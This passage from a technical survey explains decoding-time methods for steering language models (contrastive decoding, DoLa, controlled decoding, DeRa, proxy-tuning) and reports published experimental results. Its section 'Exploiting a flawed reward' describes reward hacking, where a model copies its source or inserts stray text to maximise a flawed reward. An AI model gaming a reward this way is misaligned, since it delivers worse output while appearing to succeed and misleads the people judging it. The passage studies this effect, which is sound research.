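| Wikipedia | 65.0% | 33.0% | 78.0 | 91.5 |
| Stories | 67.0% | 32.0% | 84.7 | 93.2 |

The graders preferred contrastive search to contrastive decoding about two to one, even though it scored well below contrastive decoding on MAUVE. Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE does not reflect human preferences and recommended judging text by coherence and diversity together. Coherence alone would also be misleading, because greedy decoding scored best on their measure of it while producing almost nothing but repetition.

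Li and colleagues compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search only on automatic measures. Human raters in their study scored contrastive decoding above ordinary sampling, but Su and Xu's result suggests that contrastive search, which uses a single model and penalizes repetition, can do at least as well on open-ended text.

### Reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried the method on problems with right and wrong answers. They changed the formula so that the large model's own preferences count as well:

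```
z_new = (1 + α) z_large − α z_small
```

This is the anti-expert-only version of DExperts, with the small model as the anti-expert. At α = 0 it is ordinary decoding, and as α grows it approaches the original contrastive rule. In the example above, A scores highest at α = 0.5 and B scores highest at α = 1. Even without a threshold, C would score highest only if α were above about 1.6. This fits O'Brien and Lewis's finding that the choice of threshold matters little as long as α stays below 1.

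The experiments used models from the first LLaMA family, which Meta released in 2023, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the small one. The prompt contained eight worked solutions, so the models wrote out their reasoning before answering (chain of thought). The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

| Large model | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
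|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| LLaMA 13B | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA 30B | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| LLaMA 65B | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

At α = 0.5, the method raised scores by 3 to 8 percentage points while using only about 3% more computation. For the largest model, raising α from 0.5 to 1 turned a 6-point gain into a 6-point loss.

The choice of small model mattered just as much. With a fully trained LLaMA 7B as the small model, the 65B model scored 49.9, slightly below its unaided score. It scored 57.0 when O'Brien and Lewis instead used a checkpoint of the 7B model from about a tenth of the way through training. Subtracting a small model that can already reason a little evidently removes useful reasoning. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, saw a larger drop, from 51.2 to 44.0, when they combined the 65B and 7B models by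 the original rule.

O'Brien and Lewis also looked into what caused the improvement. The model copied less from the question with contrastive decoding. In a hand check of 100 problems, it skipped fewer steps and misunderstood fewer questions but made more arithmetic errors (8 instead of 4). Wrong answers in that sample fell only from 54 to 52, so the breakdown is weak evidence about the cause.

The contrast did not help with every kind of question. When the examples in the prompt gave answers without reasoning, it had no consistent benefit. On MATH, a much harder problem set, the 65B model scored 10.6 without the contrast and 10.3 with it. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 72.2% to 69.9%. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the method amplifies skills that the large model has learned better than the small one, so it can't help with problems far beyond both.

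These models were untuned, meaning they had not been trained to follow instructions, and O'Brien and Lewis left open how the method would affect larger, tuned ones. Later work has often replaced the small model with something else. The survey *Beyond Tokens* describes a method that contrasts the model with a weakened version of itself, made for instance by storing its parameters less precisely. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts a tuned model with its untuned version to write training data for other models.

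### With and without a document

The two sets of logits can also come from one model with two different inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, wanted models to rely on a document in the prompt when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. When they gave LLaMA a text stating that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many times Argentina had won, it still answered "Two".

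Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice at each step, once with the document and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

```
z_new = (1 + α) z_with − α z_without
```

The method boosts answers that the document makes much more likely, but not those the model would have given anyway. It needs only output logits and no second model, though it roughly doubles the number of model runs.

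Shi and colleagues tested it on NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with documents in which another name replaces the true answer. A model that follows the document should give the replacement. With α at 1, LLaMA 30B did so 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. Summaries of news articles also became more faithful to their sources. The exception was FLAN-T5, which had learned to answer such questions from documents during training. The accuracy of its 11-billion-parameter version on the original documents fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

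Newer models follow documents better on their own, and context-aware decoding often makes their answers worse. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, tested the method on two sizes of Llama 3.1 and on Ministral 3 8B. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers with the document, first under ordinary decoding and then under context-aware decoding. GPT-4o mini judged whether the answers were correct.

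| Type of document | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name replaces the answer (NQ-Swap) | 62.2 → 64.0 | 64.8 → 71.0 | 62.0 → 63.9 |
| Restates the correct answer | 89.6 → 75.6 | 92.8 → 67.6 | 87.9 → 79.0 |
| Contains a similar but wrong detail | 51.3 → 32.5 | 57.8 → 29.8 | 52.8 → 41.0 |
| Table for a word problem | 54.4 → 49.1 | 60.0 → 49.9 | 63.4 → 62.7 |

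The method helped on only one of ten question sets, NQ-Swap. On the other nine, all three models did worse with it. A stricter measure, which required the exact wording of the reference answer, had shown large gains on some of these nine sets. On the word problems, for example, Ministral's score rose from 31.8% to 52.2%. Since the judge's scores showed no such gain, the contrast probably changed the form of the answers more than their correctness.

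The formula explains the losses on documents that restate the correct answer. Suppose a document lowers the right name's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises a wrong name's from 0.05 to 0.3. At α = 1, the right name gets a weight of 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4 and the wrong one 0.3² / 0.05 = 1.8, so the wrong name scores higher. In one of Tao and Agrawal's examples, a model correctly answered that Michael Gambon played Dumbledore after the first actor died, both with and without a document that mentioned Gambon. With context-aware decoding, it answered "Richard Harris", the first actor.

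Weakening the contrast when the two distributions are similar can limit the damage. AdaCAD, a 2025 variant that does this, scored 48.5% with Llama 3.1 8B on the misleading documents and 66.1% on NQ-Swap.

Tao and Agrawal's own method mostly chooses between the distributions with and without the document. If the two nearly agree and the model is confident without the document, the method ignores the document. Otherwise it uses the distribution with the document, and it applies a contrast only if no token in that distribution is clearly the most likely. It applied the contrast to 1% to 2% of tokens, and in a small test a version without the contrast did about equally well. Deciding which distribution to use therefore seems to matter more than exaggerating the difference between them. Tao and Agrawal could not test any of these methods on GPT-5.2 because OpenAI did not expose its logits.

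### Images and sound

Models that describe pictures sometimes mention objects that aren't there. A popular remedy, visual contrastive decoding, runs the model on the picture and on a noisy copy, then subtracts the noisy copy's logits from the original's. With the noisy copy, the model should have to guess based on which objects usually appear together, so the subtraction should remove those guesses.

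Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether contrastive decoding works for this reason. They had three models describe 500 photographs and counted the captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the photograph. They also ran the plausibility threshold without the contrast, with c = 0.1.

| Decoding method | LLaVA 1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
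|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Contrast with a noisy picture, plus threshold | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Threshold alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The threshold did better without the contrast than with it on all three models, and greedy decoding did best. The threshold stops the sampler from drawing unlikely tokens, which makes the output more like that of greedy decoding. On LLaVA, replacing the contrast with random numbers of similar size lowered the share of faulty captions from 57.2% to 51.4%.

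They also found that in LLaVA's captions, the contrast raised the logits of absent objects about two thirds of the time, although it is meant to lower them. A separate test with yes-or-no questions suggests why. Even when the picture was noisy, the model's internal state still indicated fairly well whether an object was present, so the subtraction largely cancelled this information out.

This criticism applies to studies that compare a contrastive method only with random sampling. It does not explain O'Brien and Lewis's results on mathematics, because their baseline was greedy decoding. They also found that the threshold alone didn't help when they took a majority vote over several sampled answers.

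Results on audio are mixed, even compared with greedy decoding. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) found that a method that manipulates the sound input raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on SAKURA, a set of questions about recordings, from 69.6% to 82.7%. It added only 1.1 points for DeSTA2.5-Audio and, on a different test, lowered Audio Flamingo 3's score from 75.0% to 73.9%.

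### Late layers against early layers: DoLa

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in LLaMA 7B), and normally only the last one produces logits. Chuang and colleagues proposed contrasting the last layer with an earlier one, based on evidence that early layers handle grammar and simple associations, while later layers add factual knowledge. When LLaMA names the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is about equally likely at every layer, but the probability of the right answer, "Olympia", rises in the later ones.

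Their method, DoLa, works as follows at each token:

1. It takes the list of numbers that several earlier layers have computed and multiplies each by the output matrix W, as if the network ended there. This gives a next-token distribution for each layer.
2. It selects the layer whose distribution differs most from the final one.
3. It subtracts that layer's log probabilities from the final layer's, among tokens that pass a plausibility threshold of 0.1.

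DoLa makes generation only 1% to 8% slower because it needs no second model or second run. But it uses the network's internal activations, so in practice it requires the weights, and full access to the output logits is not enough.

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa mainly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. LLaMA 65B gave answers that were both truthful and informative 34.8% of the time by itself and 49.2% with DoLa. Contrastive decoding with LLaMA 7B as the small model reached 43.4%. When LLaMA 33B was the large model, contrastive decoding answered "I have no comment" to 63% of the questions. The prompt had suggested this reply, and the larger model was better at following the prompt, so the contrast probably exaggerated that difference too.

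The improvement has mostly failed to carry over to later models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models and found an error in the original scoring. In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, an answer's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Chuang and colleagues had added up the raw differences between layers without first turning them into probabilities with softmax. An extra token can't raise a sum of log probabilities, which are never positive, but it can raise a sum of raw differences, so the totals could favour or penalize an answer for its length.

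The table shows how much of the total probability went to true answers, in percent, for some of these models.

| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, original scoring | 41 | 64 |
| LLaMA 7B, corrected scoring | 41 | 52 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 48 | 48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49 | 49 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 58 | 51 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 63 | 46 |

The correction halved the gain for LLaMA 7B. Most later models gained nothing, and both Qwen models got worse, even though the researchers had tuned the settings for each model. On FACTOR, which tests whether a model picks the factually correct continuation of a news text, LLaMA 7B improved from 58% to 63%, Pythia dropped by 3 points, and the other eight models changed by at most one point.

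Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the layers. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low and then rose sharply at the same layer. Earlier layers therefore contain little that could separate the two.

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) nevertheless reports clear gains from DoLa on models outside the LLaMA family. On the same TruthfulQA measure, DoLa raised Gemma 7B from 47.5% to 57.7% and Mistral 7B v0.1 from 48.0% to 56.3%. Sakai and colleagues also developed versions that choose the earlier layer based on which parts of the text the model is attending to, and these often did slightly better than DoLa. However, they followed the original evaluation procedure. Da Silva and colleagues found no gain for the same Mistral model with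 corrected scoring, so much of the reported improvement may come from the scoring error.

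## Steering by a predicted reward: controlled decoding

The expert and contrastive methods steer by comparing next-token probabilities, which don't directly estimate how good the finished answer will be. Many developers measure this with a reward model, a network that scores complete answers and usually learns to do so from people's choices between pairs of answers. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a scorer to predict this reward from an unfinished answer, and used its predictions to change the base model's logits. FUDGE had done something similar for yes-or-no properties. Controlled decoding extends the idea to any numerical reward and connects it to the objective that developers use to train chatbots.

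### Expected reward minus a penalty

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The usual aim is to maximise

```
expected reward − β × KL(π‖p)
```

Here p is the base model and π is the model after the change. The expected reward is the average score of the answers that π writes. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from p:

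```
KL(π‖p) = Σ_i π_i log(π_i / p_i)
```

The KL divergence between π and the base model p is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as π puts more weight on outputs that are improbable under p. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, a model could raise its score by giving up qualities the reward model doesn't measure, such as natural wording.

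Controlled decoding pursues the same aim one token at a time and leaves the parameters alone. Let V_i be the value of token i, meaning the average reward of the finished answers if the next token is i and the base model writes the rest. At each step the method needs the distribution π that maximises

```
Σ_i π_i V_i − β Σ_i π_i log(π_i / p_i)
```

The solution takes three steps:

1. The two sums combine into −β Σ_i π_i log(π_i / w_i), where w_i = p_i × exp(V_i/β).
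2. Dividing the weights w_i by their total, W, turns them into a probability distribution, q. The expression becomes β log W − β KL(π‖q).
3. The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = q.

The best next-token distribution is therefore

```
π_i ∝ p_i × exp(V_i / β)
```

As with DExperts, multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits, so the method simply adds V/β to each token's logit at every step.

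For example, suppose the base model gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B 0.3, with values of 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, B's logit rises by 2, so its weight becomes 0.3 × 7.39 = 2.22, while A's stays at 0.7. Dividing by the total gives A a probability of 0.24 and B 0.76. The table compares this choice with two alternatives.

| Next-token distribution | Average value | KL divergence | Average value − 0.5 × KL |
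|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (A 0.70, B 0.30) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Steered (A 0.24, B 0.76) | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Always B | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 |

Always choosing B gets the highest value but incurs too large a penalty for departing from the base model. A larger penalty weight β keeps the result closer to the base model. With β = 2, B's probability rises only to 0.41.

### Learning the value of unfinished text

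The reward model scores only complete answers, so the scorer needs its own training. Mudgal and colleagues tried two ways of training it. In the first, which follows FUDGE, the base model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the scorer learns to predict the final score from every opening portion of each answer. These targets are noisy, because the same opening can lead to good and bad endings. But training minimises the squared error, and the prediction that does this is the average final score for that opening, which is V.

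The second way, CD-Q, uses the scorer's own predictions as targets. The target for an unfinished text is the average of the scorer's predictions after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probability for that token. In the example above, it would be 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Only complete answers get their actual reward as a target, and training gradually passes this information back to earlier positions. CD-Q can learn from existing answers from any source, but it needs the base model's probabilities during training.

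### Choosing among short passages

Mudgal and colleagues also developed a blockwise version that doesn't touch the logits:

1. The base model writes several different continuations of, say, 32 tokens each.
2. The scorer predicts the reward for each.
3. The method keeps the best continuation, discards the others and repeats until the answer is complete.

This needs far less access than adding V/β to every logit. A service only has to continue a partial answer and return text, and the scorer takes that text as input, so it doesn't need to share the base model's vocabulary. It also takes fewer requests. If the service returns several continuations per request, the earlier example of a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer would take 16 requests instead of 500 with blocks of 32 tokens, and about 20,000 input tokens instead of 625,000.

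The obvious alternative is best-of-n sampling, in which the base model generates n complete answers and the reward model selects one. The blockwise method can keep a good opening and sample new continuations, whereas best-of-n discards the opening if the ending is poor. The blockwise method also lets a reader see the first words sooner, because it can display each passage immediately after selecting it.

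### Tests against best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Mudgal and colleagues used the smallest model in Google's 2023 PaLM 2 family to compare controlled decoding with best-of-n and three training methods: PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPO and IPO, which train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They measured each method's improvement at different KL divergences from the base model.

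In the first test, the reward was the length of the answer. Blockwise CD-Q with 6 candidates per passage produced answers about as long as best-of-n did with 50 candidates, at a similar KL divergence. Both did better than all three training methods.

The second test used a reward model for helpful and harmless conversation, and a larger PaLM 2 model judged the answers. Steering token by token brought little improvement. The blockwise version did much better than PPO and IPO but fell short of best-of-n. On summaries of Reddit posts, it again did much better than IPO but fell short of best-of-n. Controlled decoding probably fell short because it depends on the CD-Q scorer, which is less accurate than the reward model that best-of-n can use directly. Given two complete answers, the reward model picked the one that people preferred 71% of the time, and the scorer did so 63% of the time.

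Training and steering also worked well together. On the conversation test, a DPO model with blockwise steering needed only 4 candidates per passage to beat the base model in about 70% of comparisons. The base model with blockwise steering needed 32 candidates to do as well.

Keeping the scorer separate also makes it easier to change the model or the rewards. When the researchers swapped in larger PaLM 2 models without retraining the scorer, the blockwise version performed about as well as best-of-n. They could also combine rewards while the model was running. Steering for helpfulness made answers longer, so they added a negative reward for length, which made the answers shorter but also less helpful. With PPO, DPO or IPO, each new combination would have required another training run.

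### Allowing for later steering

The definition of V assumes that the base model writes the rest of the answer unaided, but controlled decoding steers the later tokens too. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Q♯* that this mismatch can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one token guarantees a reward of 0.1, and another gives a 5% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise no reward. The average rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so controlled decoding favours the first token. But steering the tokens after the second one could raise the 5% chance, which could make it the better choice.

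The value that solves the KL-penalised problem for a whole answer takes this into account:

```
V = β log E[exp(r / β)]
```

Here r is the final reward and E is the average over the base model's continuations. High rewards count for more than in an ordinary average. With β = 0.1, the first token's value is still 0.1, and the second token's is 0.70.

Zhou and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter scorer for this quantity and compared it with controlled decoding on two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage solved in one attempt, followed by the KL divergence from the base model.

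| Test and base model | Unsteered | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.80 | 8.69 |

Q♯ was only 0.6 to 2.2 points more accurate, but it moved less than half as far from the base model. The new formula accounts for only part of this improvement, because Q♯ also retrains its scorer on text from the steered model. A second round of this training raised accuracy on a GSM8K validation set from 82.3% to 83.5%.

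A small scorer can also help a much larger model. The 1-billion-parameter scorer raised Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH, and a 3-billion-parameter one raised it to 64.1%.

### Changing the strength of alignment: DeRa

After a developer has trained a model with a reward and a KL penalty, a user can change the size of that penalty without a scorer. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called DeRa. It uses a reference model and an aligned model, which is a copy of the reference model further trained on human preferences.

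The derivation starts from the same solution as before, applied to whole answers. Ideal training with a penalty of β gives each answer a probability proportional to p × exp(r/β), where p is its probability under the reference model. The log ratio of the two models' probabilities is therefore an implied reward, r/β plus a constant. Multiplying this log ratio by a number λ and adding it back to the reference model gives the result of training with a penalty of β/λ. Applied to each token, this becomes

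```
z_new = λ z_aligned + (1 − λ) z_reference
```

At λ = 0 the formula gives the reference model, and at λ = 1 the aligned one. Values between 0 and 1 correspond to a stronger penalty than the developer used, and values above 1 to a weaker one. In the earlier example, the aligned model would give B a probability of 0.76. DeRa would give it 0.54 at λ = 0.5 and 0.96 at λ = 2. Recalculating from the values with β = 1 and β = 0.25 gives the same probabilities.

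For answers longer than one token, the formula is only an approximation, so Liu, Guo and colleagues compared it with actual retraining. They trained a small model to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1, varied λ from 0.5 to 10, and trained separate models with the corresponding penalties. A PaLM 2 model judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The results for DeRa and the retrained models mostly matched, and both did better with a weaker penalty than the original. A second measure checked whether the models gave higher probability to summaries that people preferred. On this measure, the results for DeRa and the retrained models diverged as λ rose above 1.

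They also applied DeRa to Zephyr 7B, an open chat model. MT-Bench scores peaked near λ = 1 but were almost as high at λ = 0.5, so the researchers retrained the model with twice the penalty. The retrained model scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of the reference model's ability in mathematics.

Because DeRa runs two models, it doubles the time and memory needed for each token. A developer can avoid this by using DeRa only to find a promising penalty, then retraining once with that penalty. Averaging the two models' parameters instead of their logits also takes less time and memory, but it worked less well.

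### Errors in the predicted value

Controlled decoding depends on the accuracy of V, and small errors in V can have large effects when β is small. Overestimating one token's value by 0.1 multiplies that token's odds by e^(0.1/β), which is a factor of 1.2 at β = 0.5 and 7.4 at β = 0.05.

Small errors can also build up over a long text. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random and should avoid c. A perfect scorer would rate a and b equally. If the scorer overrates text ending in a by 10%, and the method multiplies the model's probabilities by the scores, a typical text of 1,000 letters will contain about 524 a's instead of 500. Chance alone would typically cause a deviation of only about 16.

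In another of their examples, the scorer detects a bad token one step late, so it gives every candidate for the current position the same value and provides no guidance. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a method that can use this late information because it sometimes deletes tokens it has already written. They prove that this prevents a broad class of errors from growing with the length of the text.

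Using a reward model on text it was not designed to judge is one source of error. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources of V on ordinary requests from AlpacaEval. A separate reward model scored the finished answers, where higher is better.

| Source of the value | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.81 | −17.96 |
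| ARGS, which applies a reward model directly to unfinished text | −9.57 | −18.05 |
| Scorer trained to predict the final reward at every position | 3.13 | −12.43 |
| Scorer whose predictions need to match the final reward only on average | 5.53 | −8.52 |

ARGS made Qwen3's answers considerably worse. The scorer in the third row helped, but it tended to give almost the same value at every position after the first few, so it hardly distinguished good continuations from bad ones. Relaxing the training target, as in the last row, let the predictions vary within an answer.

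According to *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025), a scorer trained on the base model's typical answers scores unusual ones inaccurately, and steering tends to produce unusual answers. Like Q♯, the paper proposes retraining the scorer on new text generated by the steered model.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use a threshold, t, instead of an exponential. Their scorer predicts the probability that the finished answer will be safe. The method rejects any token for which this probability is below t and otherwise leaves the base model's probabilities as they are. An error in the prediction therefore matters only if it moves a token across the threshold.

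They also derive a limit on unnecessary interventions. If the base model answers every prompt safely with probability s, and V is exact, the method changes at most this share of the answers that would have been safe anyway:

```
t / (1 − t) × (1 − s) / s
```

For s = 0.9, the limit is 11% at t = 0.5 and 3% at t = 0.2. Since a real scorer is never exact, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers.

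On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, 76% of the base model's answers were harmless. The filter raised this to 93.5%, and controlled decoding raised it to 79.5%. When the researchers added heavy random noise to the predicted values, the filter's figure fell to 87.5%, while controlled decoding's stayed at 79.5%. The comparison probably understates what controlled decoding can do, because its setting corresponded to β = 5, which can multiply a token's odds by at most 1.22 when values lie between 0 and 1. Llama 3.1 8B both provided the safety labels for training the scorer and judged the results, so the filter may partly have learned that model's quirks.

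### Exploiting a flawed reward

Even a perfect prediction of the reward can lead to bad text if the reward is flawed. Liu, Guo and colleagues showed this with a reward for summaries of a certain length. A model can get the full reward by copying the source and cutting it off at the right point. As they increased λ, the length reward rose and the quality of the summaries fell.

The same happened with a more realistic reward. A PaLM 2 model had to turn lists of arguments into prose without adding anything, and the reward favored outputs without additions. At λ = 2, the model wrote readable text and added less. At λ = 5, it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray numbers and code.

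*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under certain conditions, pursuing an imperfect reward too far inevitably makes answers worse. Best-of-n also has this problem, because a larger n makes it more likely that one of the answers exploits an error in the reward model. The paper's remedy, HedgeTune, searches for the setting at which true quality peaks, which requires some measure of true quality. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) addresses a related problem by calculating the balance between a reward and a safety cost from a safety constraint, instead of requiring manual tuning.

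### Cost per token and newer methods

Steering token by token requires running the scorer at every step. One design scores the whole vocabulary in a single run, and another scores each candidate token in a separate calculation. The second design was slightly more accurate in Zhou and colleagues' tests (82.3% against 81.4% on GSM8K), but because of the extra calculations, methods that use it usually score only the most likely tokens.

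Hu, Zhang and colleagues reduce computation by steering only where the base model is unsure of the next token, as measured by entropy. The best results came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering about 20% usually matched best-of-n with eight answers, using roughly a quarter of the computation. Steering every token was often worse than steering only some, and for Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, increasing the steering strength on every token made ordinary answers much worse.

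They also steered versions of Qwen3 that had not been trained to follow instructions. With 20% to 40% of tokens steered, these models matched or beat Qwen's instruction-trained versions on most tests. The scores came from a reward model in the same series as the one used to train the scorer, which may have favoured the method. But GPT-4o ranked the steering and search methods similarly in a smaller check.

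Untuned Llama 3 models caught up with their instruction-trained versions on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the base models' poor fluency. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes this as a general limit of methods that choose among a base model's samples, since they can't select a good answer that the model never produces. It instead proposes calculating how changes to the text would affect the reward and inserting a few tokens that steer the model toward a better answer.

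Some rewards don't need a trained scorer. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the KL-penalised formula to make a model try different approaches to the same problem. While the model writes several answers at once, a small network learns to predict the output of the model's last layer from the output of its first. Where the predictions are poor, the text is probably unlike anything in the answers so far, and the method favours tokens that lead to more text of this kind. This slows generation by less than 5% and makes it more likely that at least one of several attempts is correct. But the method uses the model's internal activations, so only someone with the weights can run it.

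## Adapting a closed model through its logits alone: proxy-tuning and Plugin

DeRa needs an aligned version of the model it steers. A developer who wants to adapt someone else's closed model has no such version and can't train one without the weights. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, proposed training a small model instead and transferring the effect to the large one during decoding. Their method, proxy-tuning, uses the DExperts formula with α = 1:

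```
z_new = z_large + (z_small,tuned − z_small,untuned)
```

The expert is a small model that has had extra training, for example in following instructions, and the anti-expert is the same model without that training. The difference between their logits reflects what the training changed. Adding this difference to the large model's logits should give roughly the result of training the large model. The method requires the large model's logits and a small model with the same vocabulary.

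### Why the difference can replace training

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) had derived the same formula a few months earlier, under the name emulated fine-tuning, in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. Their example is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model answers with a place but can't identify the right one. The large untuned model encodes the right facts, but its output strays from the question. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

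| Next token | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Ratio | Large, untuned | Large, proxy-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 (his birth year) | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Paris (correct) | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Another city | 0.20 | 0.49 | 2.45 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the large untuned model's probabilities by the ratios reduces the year's probability to almost zero. Both cities have the same ratio, so Paris remains nine times as likely as the other city.

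Mitchell and colleagues justify the formula with the same implied reward as DeRa, the log ratio of a model's probabilities after training to those before it. The justification holds even if the developers never used a reward, because any tuned model is the ideal result of KL-penalised training on its own implied reward. Proxy-tuning calculates the implied reward from the small models and applies it to the large one, again as a token-by-token approximation. It therefore works like controlled decoding but needs no separately trained scorer.

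### The assumption about scale

If the tuned and untuned helpers were as large as the base model, the untuned logits would cancel, leaving exactly the logits of the tuned large model. With small helpers, proxy-tuning is accurate only if training would have changed the large model's logits in the same way it changed the small model's.

This can fail even when the small model learns the right adjustment. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that in the Qwen2.5 family, the gap between the largest and the 16th-largest logit grows from 14.0 in the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 20.9 in the 7-billion one. Adding 14 to the 16th token's logit would tie it with the top token in the smaller model but leave it 6.9 behind in the larger one, at odds of about 1 to 1,000 against the top token. The paper suggests rescaling one model's logits to match the spread of the other's before combining the two.

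*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to keep a model from using knowledge of later events when it makes predictions about the past. The paper notes that the formula can recover the desired model exactly only if the change is linear in the logits, so it also tries a cruder rule that bans the k tokens one small model favours most strongly over the other.

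### Experiments with Llama 2

Liu and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on Llama 2, which Meta had released in untuned and chat versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They steered the larger untuned models with the two 7B versions and compared the results with those of Meta's chat models. The table shows the scores for the 70B model, in percent.

| Test | 7B chat alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
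|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm: answers that GPT-4 preferred to an older OpenAI model's | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K: school mathematics | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen: toxic replies to hateful prompts (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA: multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA: written answers both true and informative | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

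Liu and colleagues found that, on average over the five tests, the method closed 88% of the gap between the untuned model and the chat model for the 70B model and 91% for the 13B one. For the 70B model, the share ranged from 53% on GSM8K to 121% on the written TruthfulQA answers, where the steered model beat the chat model.

These averages overstate the method's benefit because the 7B chat model already does well on most of these tests. By the same measure, it alone would close about 76% of the gap to the 70B chat model. The steered 70B model beat the 7B chat model by 9 points in mathematics and by 3 to 6 points on AlpacaFarm and TruthfulQA. Tuning the 70B model directly would have added another 20 points in mathematics.

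The TruthfulQA result may reflect a real advantage. The steered 70B model's written answers were true 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the chat model, and the two models' answers were almost equally informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model's parameters can damage knowledge that steering leaves intact. The steered model may also score higher partly because it is more cautious. When Liu's team raised α from 0.2 to 2 in a separate test, the answers became steadily more truthful, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, perhaps because strong steering makes the model decline more questions. Values of α above 1 exaggerate the effect of training, which researchers also do deliberately to test models.

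An analysis of individual tokens in the steered 13B model suggests that the small models mostly contribute style and ways of reasoning. In equations, steering raised the probability of the chosen tokens by 0.131 on average to the left of the equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 to the right, where it gives the result. On TruthfulQA, steering promoted words from phrases such as "is a common myth".

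Steering changed the most likely token at only 14% to 25% of positions, most often near the start of an answer. Yet steering only the first few tokens, as SafeDecoding does, worked poorly because the untuned model then tended to repeat itself endlessly.

### Specialised skills

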